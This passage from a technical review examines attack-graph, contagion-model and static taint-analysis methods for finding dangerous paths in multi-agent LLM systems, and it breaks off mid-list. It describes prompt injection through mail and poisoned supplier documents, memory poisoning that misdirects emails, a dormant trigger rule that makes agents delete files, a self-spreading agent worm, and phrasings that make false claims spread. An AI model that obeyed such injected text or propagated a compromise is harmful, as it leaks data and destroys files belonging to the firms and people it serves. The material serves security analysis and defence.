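|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Prompt injection | None |
| Fetcher | Fetching malicious mail | Orchestrator's prompt injection |
| Categorizer | Manipulation through stress | Fetcher's malicious mail |
| Categorizer | Miscategorisation | Fetcher's malicious mail |
| Drafter | Leaking instructions | Orchestrator's prompt injection, categorizer's manipulation |
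| Drafter | Leaking data | Orchestrator's prompt injection, categorizer's miscategorisation, drafter's leak of instructions |

The graph splits at the categorizer and rejoins at the drafter. Gandhi and colleagues say this kind of application can offer an attacker several paths and alternative goals. But under their rule, the data leak depends on both branches. An attacker who guessed how the application worked could presumably send the second email without the first, and the graph has no path for that attack.

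### What the case studies test

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. This is weak evidence that it would find others, because they wrote the rules for the same scenarios that the rules reproduce. One of the rules' conclusions is called "vulnerable to malicious mail fetch", and the rules name particular attacks, such as "Malicious_Link_Injection". MulVAL's rules apply to any flaw with a given effect, so a newly discovered flaw usually needs only a new fact. In ATAG, a new kind of attack may also need a new rule, which someone can write only after thinking of the attack.

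The email responder also shows that a graph can put the entry point in the wrong place. The attacker's text arrives by email, through the fetcher. But ATAG's rules can start an attack only at an agent that receives the user's input, so the graph starts at the orchestrator, whose input is a request such as "Handle today's emails". If an analyst recorded that the orchestrator had input sanitisation, the whole graph would disappear, but the malicious email would still arrive unless the filter also covered the mail that the orchestrator passes on. The office assistant has the same problem because the false address enters through document search. An analyst would need to add a new rule before ATAG could derive anything for it.

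Small errors in the facts can have the same effect. In the printed trip planner, the research agent is "travelResearch" in some facts and "travelRsrch" in others, and in the email responder, no fact names the categorizer's model. Neither derivation would finish if run exactly as printed. These are probably slips in the paper, since it includes the finished graphs, but a firm that made a similar slip would see no attack path and no error message.

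ATAG's inference does not account for persistence. An analyst can specify that two agents communicate through long-term memory, but every published rule has a wildcard in that position, so it matches any channel. For example, an analyst could represent the office assistant's two sessions as two agents joined by long-term memory. Changing the channel to direct output would give the same conclusions, even though an attack through direct output would finish in minutes and one through memory could stay in the notes for weeks before taking effect.

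An attack graph also treats a guardrail as either present or missing. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the strictest written restriction made models less likely to put prohibited details into a tool call, but they sometimes still did. Recording that guardrail as present would remove a path that still works, and recording it as missing would ignore most of its benefit.

A stronger test would fix the rules in advance and then have independent attackers target an application the rules' writers had never seen. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) reports a test of this kind for MulVAL. The researchers gave MulVAL scans of 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, and two teams of security specialists attacked the machines for two days.

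| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can gain full control | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| The attacker cannot gain full control | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers did better against machines that MulVAL had declared safe. The 74 machines that survived despite a predicted path are hard to interpret, because the teams may have run out of time or not tried that path. The 34 wrongly declared safe are clear errors, and in every case the scanner had missed the flaw the attackers used. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions. The other 27 stayed wrong because MulVAL assumed that a remote attack gives an intruder an ordinary user's privileges, when these attacks gave full control.

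After Sommestad and Sandström corrected both problems, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. The errors had come from the facts and the assumptions about each flaw's effect, not from the logic. ATAG depends on the same kinds of input, and both are harder to obtain for a language model. No scanner lists the texts a model will obey, and an attack's effect can change with the wording, the memory system and the position of the text in the context.

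### A graph drawn by hand

The causal threat graph that Dehghantanha and Homayoun published in March 2026 does not need a database. Its nodes are stages of the agent's work or states of the system, and each edge is labelled with the attacker's technique and its prerequisites. One path goes from a malicious document in a search collection, through retrieval, to an unsafe action by the model. Dashed edges mark the points where a defence could interrupt the attack.

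The graph has no inference rules, so a person has to think of each path and draw it. It is useful for explaining a known attack or discussing where to put a safeguard, but it can't reveal a route that nobody has considered. The paper covers persistence more fully than ATAG, with a separate table that lists where each type of attack can survive, such as a search index, a workspace or the agent's memory. However, the table doesn't affect the graph's paths.

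Their graph is also acyclic, so no path returns to a node it has already visited. Poisoned memory creates such a loop when a false note gives rise to new ones. To show this in an acyclic graph, an analyst would need a separate copy of the memory for each session. MulVAL allows loops. Ou and colleagues (2006) describe an attacker who can alter files after gaining control of a machine, and can gain control by altering files. They point out that some loops add nothing, because each fact is true only if the other already is, while others belong to real attack paths.

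### HarmFlow: letting a model draw the edges

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build a much larger graph and then tested its paths on working agents. The simulated environment had 30 services, including email, file storage, payments and messaging, with 914 tools in total. For each tool, Claude Opus 4.8 listed the preconditions for using it, its effects and the harms it could contribute to. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and permission to share. It gives the recipient access to the document, which is harmful if the recipient shouldn't have it.

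The graph, which they call HarmFlow, has an edge from one tool to another wherever the model judged that an effect of the first could meet a precondition of the second. For example, creating a document can provide the document that the sharing tool requires, but reading one doesn't provide permission to share it. The graph has 29,367 edges, about 3.5% of all possible pairs. One matching precondition is enough for an edge, so the second tool's other preconditions may still be unmet. An edge therefore shows less than a MulVAL derivation, which requires every condition of a rule to hold. Jung and colleagues give no error rate for the model's judgements about edges.

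Each tool leads to 32 others on average, so nobody could test every long path. The system starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and walks backwards along random edges. Claude then turns the path into a scenario with a harmless request from a user and a starting environment in which something can go wrong. The cause may be a prompt injection, a poisoned memory, bad planning or a failure of human oversight. The agent under test receives the request and a series of follow-up messages, which the system adapts to the agent's responses.

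When a path causes harm, the system replaces some of the path's less important tools with neighbouring ones in the graph and tries again. When a path gets stuck at a tool, the system revises that tool's preconditions, updates the edges and builds a new route to it. One blocked path began with a request for a treasury report and failed because a database query lacked an authenticated source. After the system added steps to supply one, the agent posted the organisation's holdings to a channel with 214 members.

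Jung and colleagues compared this method with two others that don't use a graph of tools. In STAC, a language model proposes chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and in TRACE, a model splits a harmful task into smaller ones. Each method produced 250 scenarios per agent. A scenario counted only if both judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed that harm had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user's requests were harmless.

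| Agent's model | TRACE | STAC | HarmFlow paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| Average | 2.7% | 10.5% | 19.2% |

The graph also led to more varied tests. Scenarios from HarmFlow used 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Variations on paths that had already caused harm succeeded 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for randomly sampled paths. Paths that had failed and were then repaired succeeded 15.5% of the time.

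The comparison is limited because Jung and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not equalise the effort that went into each method. The rates also depend heavily on the judges. If a scenario counted when either judge confirmed harm, the average for HarmFlow would rise from 19.2% to 43.1%.

These figures also aren't attack success rates. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team, and the agent posts the customer's address, purchases and refunds to a channel that an outside collections company can read. The outcome resembles the office assistant's misdirected invoices, but the published description mentions no attacker. Follow-up messages also seem to matter. Both judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in only 1.1% of scenarios, though Jung and colleagues caution that this doesn't isolate the effect of later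 messages.

HarmFlow can find a harmful path that no analyst had in mind, something neither of ATAG's case studies demonstrated. But it samples paths, so a run that finds no harmful path doesn't prove that none exists. It also tests each scenario as one continuous episode. A path could include one tool that writes a note and another that reads it, but the tests don't follow a false address from one session into another employee's request a week later.

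## Can a graph say how likely a cascade is, and which defences would stop it?

An attack graph shows the paths by which a compromise could spread. A firm with limited time also needs to know which path is most likely to work and which control would close the most paths. The graph is enough to identify that control, but estimating how likely each path is to work requires numbers that are hard to obtain for AI agents.

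### How ATAG scores a path

ATAG takes its numbers from the attack success rates in its database. Gandhi and colleagues describe two scores. The first rates a single agent by multiplying its number of links to other agents by the success rate of a known attack on its model. An agent with four links and an attack success rate of 60% scores 2.4. This score can help to rank agents, but it isn't a probability.

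The second score is for a whole path, and ATAG calculates it by working forward from the entry point. At each rule, it multiplies the success rate of the required attack by the scores of any earlier conclusions the rule depends on, and by a score for the rule itself. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, ATAG keeps the highest result. The path's score is the score of its final conclusion. If each of the trip planner's three steps had a success rate of 0.6 and the rules scored 1, the path would score 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

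Keeping only the highest result understates the risk when an attacker has several routes. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%, but ATAG would record 30%.

The procedure can also count one step several times. In the email responder, the final data leak depends on the orchestrator's prompt injection both directly and through the miscategorisation and the leak of instructions. If every rate is 0.6, the procedure gives a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the attack has only six distinct steps, so even if all six were independent, the probability would be 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

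### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying separately measured success rates gives the probability of the whole path only if the steps succeed or fail independently. If an attack fools each of three agents 60% of the time, and the results are independent, it fools all three 21.6% of the time. But if the agents run on the same model and fall for the same inputs, any text that fools the first also fools the other two, and the path works 60% of the time. It's also possible that the texts that fool the first two agents never fool the third, in which case the path never works. Given only the three rates, the path's probability could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

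Shared failures are likely in both of ATAG's case studies, because every agent runs on GPT-4o-mini. Three of the six steps in the email responder also rely on the same listed attack, context ignoring, so ATAG multiplies by the same rate three times.

Dependence between steps can change which path is the most dangerous. ATAG would rank a path of two steps, each with a probability of 0.7, above a path of three steps, each with a probability of 0.6, because the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.216. But if the two steps are independent and the three always succeed or fail together, the longer path is more likely, at 0.6.

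Analysts can avoid the assumption by measuring each rate only among the trials that got through the previous step, which makes the product exact. Tian and colleagues did this when they took the questions for which the memory had returned a planted record and measured how often the model followed it. But ATAG's rates come from separate studies with different attacks and set-ups, and nobody measured them in sequence along the path that ATAG scores.

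An attacker can also try again. If attempts are independent, a path that works 21.6% of the time has a 70% chance of working at least once in five attempts. Repeating the same text may add little if the model always rejects it, but an attacker can vary the text. In Hofer and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5, trying four texts instead of one made at least one success far more likely.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks that adapted to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports on many of these defences gave attack success rates near zero. An ATAG score based on those original rates would have been far too low.

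### Which conditions to remove

An analyst can find the controls that would block every path to the harmful outcome without using probabilities. A cut set is a set of conditions whose removal blocks all of those paths. It is minimal if no smaller set within it would do the same.

So far, the office assistant's graph has had one path, through memory. Suppose that in session two the assistant also searches the shared folder for the supplier's latest details. One new fact, `reads(session2, sharedFolder)`, lets rule R1 put the supplier document straight into session two's context. The attacker now has two paths:

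- **Direct:** session two finds the supplier document.
- **Through memory:** session one finds the document and saves the address, and session two recalls it.

Both paths require that outsiders can write to the folder, and both end with session two reading the customer files and sending an email to an unchecked address. A cut set must remove one of these shared conditions, or one condition from each path. This gives seven minimal cut sets.

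| Conditions removed | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can write to the folder | Suppliers can't upload their documents |
| Session two reads the customer files | The assistant can't write the summary |
| Session two sends email | The assistant can't send the summary |
| The email tool accepts unchecked addresses | Somebody has to approve new addresses |
| Session two searches the folder; session one searches the folder | The assistant can't use supplier documents |
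| Session two searches the folder; session one saves notes | Session two has neither the documents nor notes based on them |
| Session two searches the folder; session two recalls notes | Same as above |

Filtering what the assistant writes to memory closes only the path through memory, so the false address can still arrive through the direct search. Checking the recipient at the email tool closes both paths. Removing any one of three other conditions would also work, but the firm would lose something it relies on the assistant or the folder to do.

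A cut set blocks every path only if each control in it works perfectly. A filter on memory would have to recognise a false address in an ordinary-looking document, whereas the email tool only has to compare an address with a list. The list also needs protection, because if the assistant can add an address to it after reading a supplier document, the attacker has a third path around the check.

### Cut sets for many agents at once

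Matsuoka applies the same method to an attack on many agents, called "Order 66" after a command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its commanders. A hidden rule lies dormant in the agents until a later message activates it, and the agents then delete every file they have permission to change.

Every path requires six conditions. An agent must hold the hidden rule, the rule must survive until needed, something must trigger it, the agent must have authority to act, a valuable target must be within reach, and the victims' recovery measures must fail. The attack must also reach enough agents, which can happen in three ways:

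1. A model or extension already contains the rule when firms install it, and a widely distributed message triggers it.
2. An attacker plants the rule after installation, for example in shared memory, and a widely distributed message triggers it.
3. Compromised agents pass the attack to one another, as a computer worm does.

Removing any of the six conditions blocks all three routes. Defenders who can't do that must stop agents from infecting one another and also block either the trigger messages or both ways of planting the rule. Scanning models before release, for example, would leave the second and third routes open.

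Matsuoka points out that some of these cuts are easier to enforce than others. Removing every hidden rule is harder because it requires judging what text or model weights mean, and those judgements may be incomplete. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce other cuts by refusing an action, protecting a file from changes or keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

The formulas behind this analysis use only "and" and "or". Matsuoka doesn't turn them into probabilities, because the available studies used incompatible scales and settings. If researchers have demonstrated every step of a path, but only separately, the paper treats the path as feasible step by step, not as an attack that anyone has observed in full. Each step's success rate may also change when the steps are combined.

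In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding extension, but a syntax error prevented it from running. Matsuoka counts this as a real incident of malicious distribution, but not of destruction. The review, which covers sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public record of an attack that completed the Order 66 path. For the office assistant, an analyst could likewise cite separate experiments on storage, recall and tool calls to show that the path is feasible, but not to claim that an attacker has used it.

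### When a compromise comes back round

An attack graph can contain a loop, such as a false note that leads to more false notes. Following the loop again adds no new facts, so the graph doesn't show whether the number of false notes is growing.

Loops can also run between agents. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, a laboratory attack on the agent framework OpenClaw, in which one message caused an agent to save the attacker's text in its startup file and pass it on to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Filtering the commands an agent could run sometimes blocked the immediate harm without stopping the spread, so an agent that did no damage could still infect one with more authority. A control at the sink can therefore block every path to one harmful action but leave the infection in place.

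A spread matrix describes how such an infection grows. Each entry is the average number of new compromises that one compromised agent causes before somebody removes it. Matsuoka's example has two classes of agent. Networked agents can write to shared memory or send messages. More isolated agents still use some of what the networked ones produce.

| Source of the compromise | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
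|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent in its own class, so neither class could sustain the spread alone. But agents also infect the other class. If the spread starts from one networked agent, the expected number of new compromises rises from 1.15 in the first generation to 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third.

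The long-run growth factor is the spectral radius of the matrix, which for a matrix like this is its largest eigenvalue. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

ρ = [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

Here ρ = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 = 1.092. Early spread grows on average if ρ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. When a and d are both below 1, the loop between the classes pushes ρ above 1 exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). In this example, bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the condition holds.

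Matsuoka then assumes that the firm isolates messages, quarantines imported material, makes stored state harder to change and removes compromised agents faster. The entries fall to 0.35 and 0.08 in the top row and 0.10 and 0.12 in the bottom row, and ρ falls to 0.381. The controls can stop a cascade by weakening the loop enough, even if they don't eliminate every infection.

All eight inputs are synthetic, as Matsuoka states, so neither result is an estimate for a real system. The conclusion is also sensitive to small errors. If one networked agent infected 0.25 isolated agents instead of 0.40, ρ would be exactly 1. Even with good inputs, the threshold describes only the average course of early spread between agents, and leaves out events such as a poisoned software update that compromises thousands of agents at once.

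### Measuring how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a single false claim through groups of agents. Their model updates sᵢ, the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, after each round t:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that agent i adopts the claim from one such agent that already holds it, and δ is the chance that agent i drops it. The formula treats these exposures as independent, much as ATAG treats the steps of a path. When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that their number will grow if βρ(A) > δ, where A is the matrix of which agents read which and ρ(A) is its spectral radius.

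The model closely matched the observed spread in four communication layouts, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0045. But the team fitted β and δ separately to each layout, so the match doesn't show that the equation can predict spread in a new system. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim.

A system can also count as safe under the threshold even though a false address could travel all the way from the office assistant's shared folder to its email tool. This can happen in a one-way chain, where the spectral radius is zero even if every agent passes the claim to the next. Analysts therefore still need path analysis for attacks that need to succeed only once.

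In two frameworks with a central coordinating agent, the infection rate depended heavily on where the false claim started. In LangGraph, the rate was 100% when the claim started at the coordinator and 9.7% when it started at an outer agent. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Xie and colleagues also built a defence that splits each message into separate claims and checks them against a record of confirmed ones. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

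Limiting who reads whom can reduce accuracy, because agents that compare answers can correct one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when a network can be both accurate and resistant to spreading errors. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. To reach 90% accuracy, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they are exposed to, the growth factor is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and 1.20 with 30. If they adopt two-thirds, every network that reaches 90% accuracy is above the threshold for errors to spread.

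This result assumes that each new link adds exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding links doesn't change the growth factor. The result also assumes that the agents' answers are independent, which may not hold for copies of one model.

Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks and found that the threshold is gradual. When a third of exposures led to adoption, a false claim reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours and 19.6% with 30. They then tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. With 2 neighbours, an average of 0.667 immediate neighbours adopted the claim, rising to 1.333 with 4 and 1.667 with 5.

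These last figures are weak evidence of how easily a model is misled. The prompt gave each agent a reliability score for its own source and for the false report, and grok-4.3 followed the scores in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents' sources had lower scores than the false report, so, by design, a third of exposures led to adoption. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a controlled test of instruction-following.

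### Predicting a system from its parts

The REPA method comes closer to what an attack graph needs, because it predicts the behaviour of a whole system from measurements of single agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran each task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. Another model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, from 0 to 1, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

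From these scores, the team estimated two matrices for each agent v:

xᵥ(in) = Aᵥfᵥ

xᵥ(out) = Mᵥxᵥ(in)

The vector fᵥ contains the changes that reach the agent from the original error and from other agents. Aᵥ converts them into a change in the agent's input, and Mᵥ converts that into a change in its output. For a new task, REPA measures only the change at the entry point and then applies the matrices in the order the agents run. It treats each round of a feedback loop as a new step, so it needs no threshold for endless growth.

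The tests covered three Qwen models and six workflows, including chains, debates and voting. The comparison method fitted a single matrix from the entry point to the final output and ignored everything in between. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the test conditions correctly by susceptibility.

| Model | Rank correlation: REPA | Rank correlation: single matrix | Average error: REPA | Average error: single matrix |
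|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 and the average error was 0.39, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm might use such a method to choose between two designs, but not to estimate how many emails would be misdirected. Yu and colleagues say that the scores aren't probabilities of failure.

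The scoring was also not fully blind. For the predictions, the scoring model received information about the inserted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence. The workflows only answered questions, so the results don't cover harmful tool calls.

A finding by Yu and colleagues bears directly on the independence assumption. When they put a factual error into an input that several agents shared, average accuracy over the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they put the same error into one agent's input. Several agents that read the same poisoned document can't be relied on to check one another.

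### Do results on accidental errors apply to attacks?

Most of these experiments inserted a plain mistake, but an attacker can choose the wording that spreads best. Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, then presented the same claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The table shows how often the claim reached the final result on logic and calculation tasks.

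| Framework | Plain claim | Presented as policy | Presented as a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | 47% | 100% | 95% |
| CrewAI | 3% | 32% | 33% |
| LangGraph | 12% | 100% | 100% |

The rate for plain claims was a poor guide to the rate for attacks. LangChain and CrewAI both resisted the plain claim almost completely, but LangChain was far more vulnerable once the wording changed. In the model, β therefore depends on the attacker's text as well as on the agents, and an estimate of β from accidental errors is likely to be too low for an attack. REPA's matrices could have the same problem, because its tests used small, fluent edits rather than text designed to spread.

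How far a message spreads depends on the authority of its source as well as its wording. In an earlier test meant to represent an accident, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, and every agent adopted it in five of six frameworks. Agents are supposed to follow such instructions, so this result probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread.

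Findings about layout are more likely to carry over from accidental errors to deliberate attacks. A central coordinator or a shared document exposes many agents to the same text either way, and an attacker who knows the layout can target them. Cut sets carry over too, because a control that completely removes a condition works regardless of what the text contains.

That is true only if the graph includes every kind of link. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models agents that can compromise one another through technical links, such as shared credentials, or by persuading one another through text. In its illustrative example, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Both numbers are below 1, but their sum is 1.2, so the infection can grow. The sum applies only if an agent compromised by either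 route can then use both. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, growth depends on the larger number, 0.8, and the infection dies out. If each compromised agent infects more than one other on average through persuasion alone, dividing the technical network into isolated blocks won't contain an outbreak, and the firm must also restrict which agents can send text to one another.

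## Can dangerous paths be found in an agent's code before it runs?

ATAG's attack graphs depend on facts that an analyst writes by hand, and a small mistake in them can hide an attack path. Many of those facts, such as which tools an agent has and where it stores its notes, are already in the agent's source code. Static taint analysis searches the code for dangerous paths without running it. Taint is a mark showing that data derives from an untrusted or secret source. The analyser marks data where it enters the program, carries the mark through each assignment, function call and return value, and reports a path if marked data reaches a sink.

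The technique suits programs in which every step of the path is a line of code. In a web shop, one line may copy a form field into a variable, another may build a database query from the variable, and a third may run the query. An agent's code often has no such chain of lines.

### Links that only the framework creates

Many developers build agents with a framework, which is a library that runs the agent loop for them. A simplified version of the office assistant might look like this:

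```
notes = SQLiteSession("office", "notes.db")
assistant = Agent(
    instructions="Help staff with supplier and customer files.",
    tools=[search_folder, read_customer_file, send_email])
Runner.run(assistant, request, session=notes)
```

No line of the agent's code passes a supplier document to `send_email`. The framework connects the two while the agent runs, by calling whichever tool the model selects. An ordinary static analyser would treat `tools=[...]` as a plain list and find no path from the document to the email.

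*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two more links of this kind. One agent can search the web and another can send email. A handoff declaration lets the first agent pass its work to the second, and a shared session lets both agents use the same stored history. Neither link appears in the code as one agent calling the other, so an ordinary analyser would miss both. It would also miss a setting that requires approval for every email.

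The analyser must also carry taint through the model. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a tool that checks automated GitHub workflows with AI steps. When the researchers stopped it from carrying taint from a model's prompt to its output, its reports fell from 519 to 117. But Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACaM* that simply passing taint from the model's input to its output breaks legitimate flows and misses real problems, because it leaves out the model's choice of which tool to call.

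### How AgentFlow turns code into graphs

AgentFlow, the analyser that Wang and colleagues built, starts by recognising the constructs that frameworks use to define agents, tools, prompts, memory and handoffs. It covers 143 constructs in five frameworks. It then traces each name back to its definition, so that an entry in a tool list leads to the tool itself and any approval setting attached to it. Finally, it records the results as facts, much like the ones that MulVAL uses:

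```
Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)
Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)
WriteState(ResearchAgent, ResearchMem)
```

From these facts, AgentFlow builds three graphs that share the same nodes.

| Graph | Meaning of an edge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One part belongs to or controls another | The research agent has a web search tool |
| Control | Execution may pass from an agent to a tool or another agent | The operations agent may call the email tool, after approval |
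| Data | Information may pass from one part to another | The research agent writes to the session, and the operations agent reads it |

The data graph has six kinds of edge. Information can pass from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool as arguments, from a tool to an agent as results, from one agent to another, from an agent to memory, and from memory to an agent.

To find risks, Wang and colleagues run a query that combines the data and control graphs:

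P2T = {(p, a, c) : p ⇝ a by data, a ⇝ c by control, and a → c is an argument edge}

Here p is a prompt, a is an agent, c is a sensitive tool, and ⇝ means a path of one or more edges. The query returns every combination in which the prompt can influence the agent and the agent can both reach the tool and pass arguments to it. The data path may run through several agents, so the query can find a prompt that influences an email through a handoff.

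AgentFlow's published query reports paths to tools whether or not an approval step guards them. AgentFlow represents approval as a node between the agent and the tool, so the tool remains reachable.

### The query on the office assistant

For the office assistant, the query would return the prompt, the assistant and the email tool. The warning is correct, but it would be the same if the assistant had no document search or notes. The query starts from the prompt, whereas the false address arrives in a supplier document.

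The data graph does have an edge for every step of the actual attack:

| Step | Edge in the data graph |
|---|---|
| The search returns the supplier document | Tool to agent, as a result |
| The assistant saves the false address | Agent to memory |
| The assistant recalls it a week later | Memory to agent |
| The assistant puts it in the recipient field | Agent to tool, as an argument |

An analyst could therefore find the path by starting the query from tools that return outside content. The query would also find a shorter path, in which the assistant reads the document and sends the email in one session. The office assistant's attack graph excluded this path from session one only because of the task the employee had set. The code allows it, because both sessions run the same program with the same tools, and another employee could ask for both steps at once. Removing the notes would block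 the longer path but not the shorter one.

### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. The median project took about 14 seconds. The query found risky paths in 238 projects (4.4%) and returned 4,357 findings, about 18 per risky project. Of those projects, 129 had a path to a tool that sends something outside, 74 to file access, 42 to database queries and 41 to running commands or code. Some had more than one kind.

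Two of the paper's authors then read the code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a real data path that ended at a tool the reviewers judged harmless: 13 only read local files, 7 ran read-only database queries and 5 were restricted calculators. So 98 of the 100 reported paths existed, and almost all the errors were about what the tool at the end could do.

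Whether a read-only tool is harmless depends on the rest of the agent. The office assistant's customer-file reader changes nothing, but it supplies the customer data in the misdirected email. A firm that filtered out read-only tools to reduce false alarms could miss part of a dangerous path.

The same paper examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reported risks, and found 9 risks that had been missed. They were missed mainly because of commands hidden inside a developer's own functions, tools attached while the program runs, and custom ways of connecting agents. AgentFlow depends on recognising a framework's standard constructs, so it is weaker on code that departs from them.

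The 4.4% figure comes from a query that starts from prompts, so it is weak evidence about poisoned documents or memory. Nearly every agent has a prompt that influences it, so in practice the query is close to a search for agents that can fill in the arguments of a sensitive tool. Wang and colleagues published no corresponding figure for paths that start in retrieved documents or stored notes.

### Starting from what a tool reads

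Santra and colleagues' analyser, ACaM, searches for injection paths by starting from outside content that a tool reads, such as a web page or a fetched file, and checking whether the tool passes it to the model. They leave out the user's prompt because it reaches the model in every agent, so tracing it would reveal nothing about a particular one.

ACaM examines each tool's code instead of relying on its description, which can leave out what the code does. In one example, a news tool stores its access token in a dictionary that other tools share, and a second tool sends the whole dictionary to a server that holds user preferences. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

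The analysis tracks secrets and untrusted content separately. On a single scale of secrecy, a public web page would have the lowest label and an access token the highest. If a tool combined the two, the result would get the highest label, and the label would not show that an outsider wrote part of it.

Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents and found 123 paths that could run an attacker's code or expose credentials. They confirmed by hand that all 123 paths existed in the code, and built working exploits for ten findings. ACaM also reported about 1,800 other paths, but a separate AI agent checked those, so the evidence for them is weaker.

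For the office assistant, ACaM could trace the supplier document from the folder through the search tool to the model. Its pattern for indirect injection ends there, but AgentFlow's query covers the path from the model to the email tool. Combining the two would give an analyst the whole single-session path. The analyst might still have to mark the folder as untrusted in the analyser, because suppliers' upload permission is probably set in the storage service and not in the agent's code.

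Unlike ATAG, ACaM shows where its analysis has gaps, because it marks code it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe.

### Paths that end in a software flaw

Other analysers look for places where a program trusts the model's output too much. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats that output as the untrusted source. It recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model and 236 functions that could be dangerous sinks. It also uses a language model to find calls that developers have wrapped in their own functions, and to discard paths that look unexploitable.

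One of their cases involves gpt-engineer, a coding agent that lets a model choose which files to edit. The program tries to confine the edits to one folder by putting the folder's name at the front of each path, but a path containing `..`, which means "go up one folder", can still lead outside it. The researchers used this to create a file in the system's root account.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. On 4,772 popular repositories, it reported 101 paths in 75 projects. The researchers submitted 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 by publication. In a separate comparison of the tool's parts, filtering by the language model cut false alarms from 168 to 36, but it also cut true alarms from 95 to 78.

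This approach would probably miss the office assistant's problem. According to Wang and colleagues, TaintP2X analyses model calls inside ordinary application code and does not directly handle agents defined by a framework. Most of its sinks correspond to familiar software flaws, such as running text as code, but the office assistant's email tool works as its developer intended.

### Testing a suspected path by running it

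A path in the code may still be impossible to exploit, for instance because a check blocks bad input. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), an analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories, and data from a recognised source could influence 41% of them. Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure, while protections or limits on use made the other 20 safe under the conditions tested. Cui did not choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often such paths are safe.

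AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, introduced, uses static analysis only to choose targets. It works in four steps:

1. It finds each call to a dangerous function and traces backwards through the functions that lead to it.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent with that request and records how close it came to the dangerous call.
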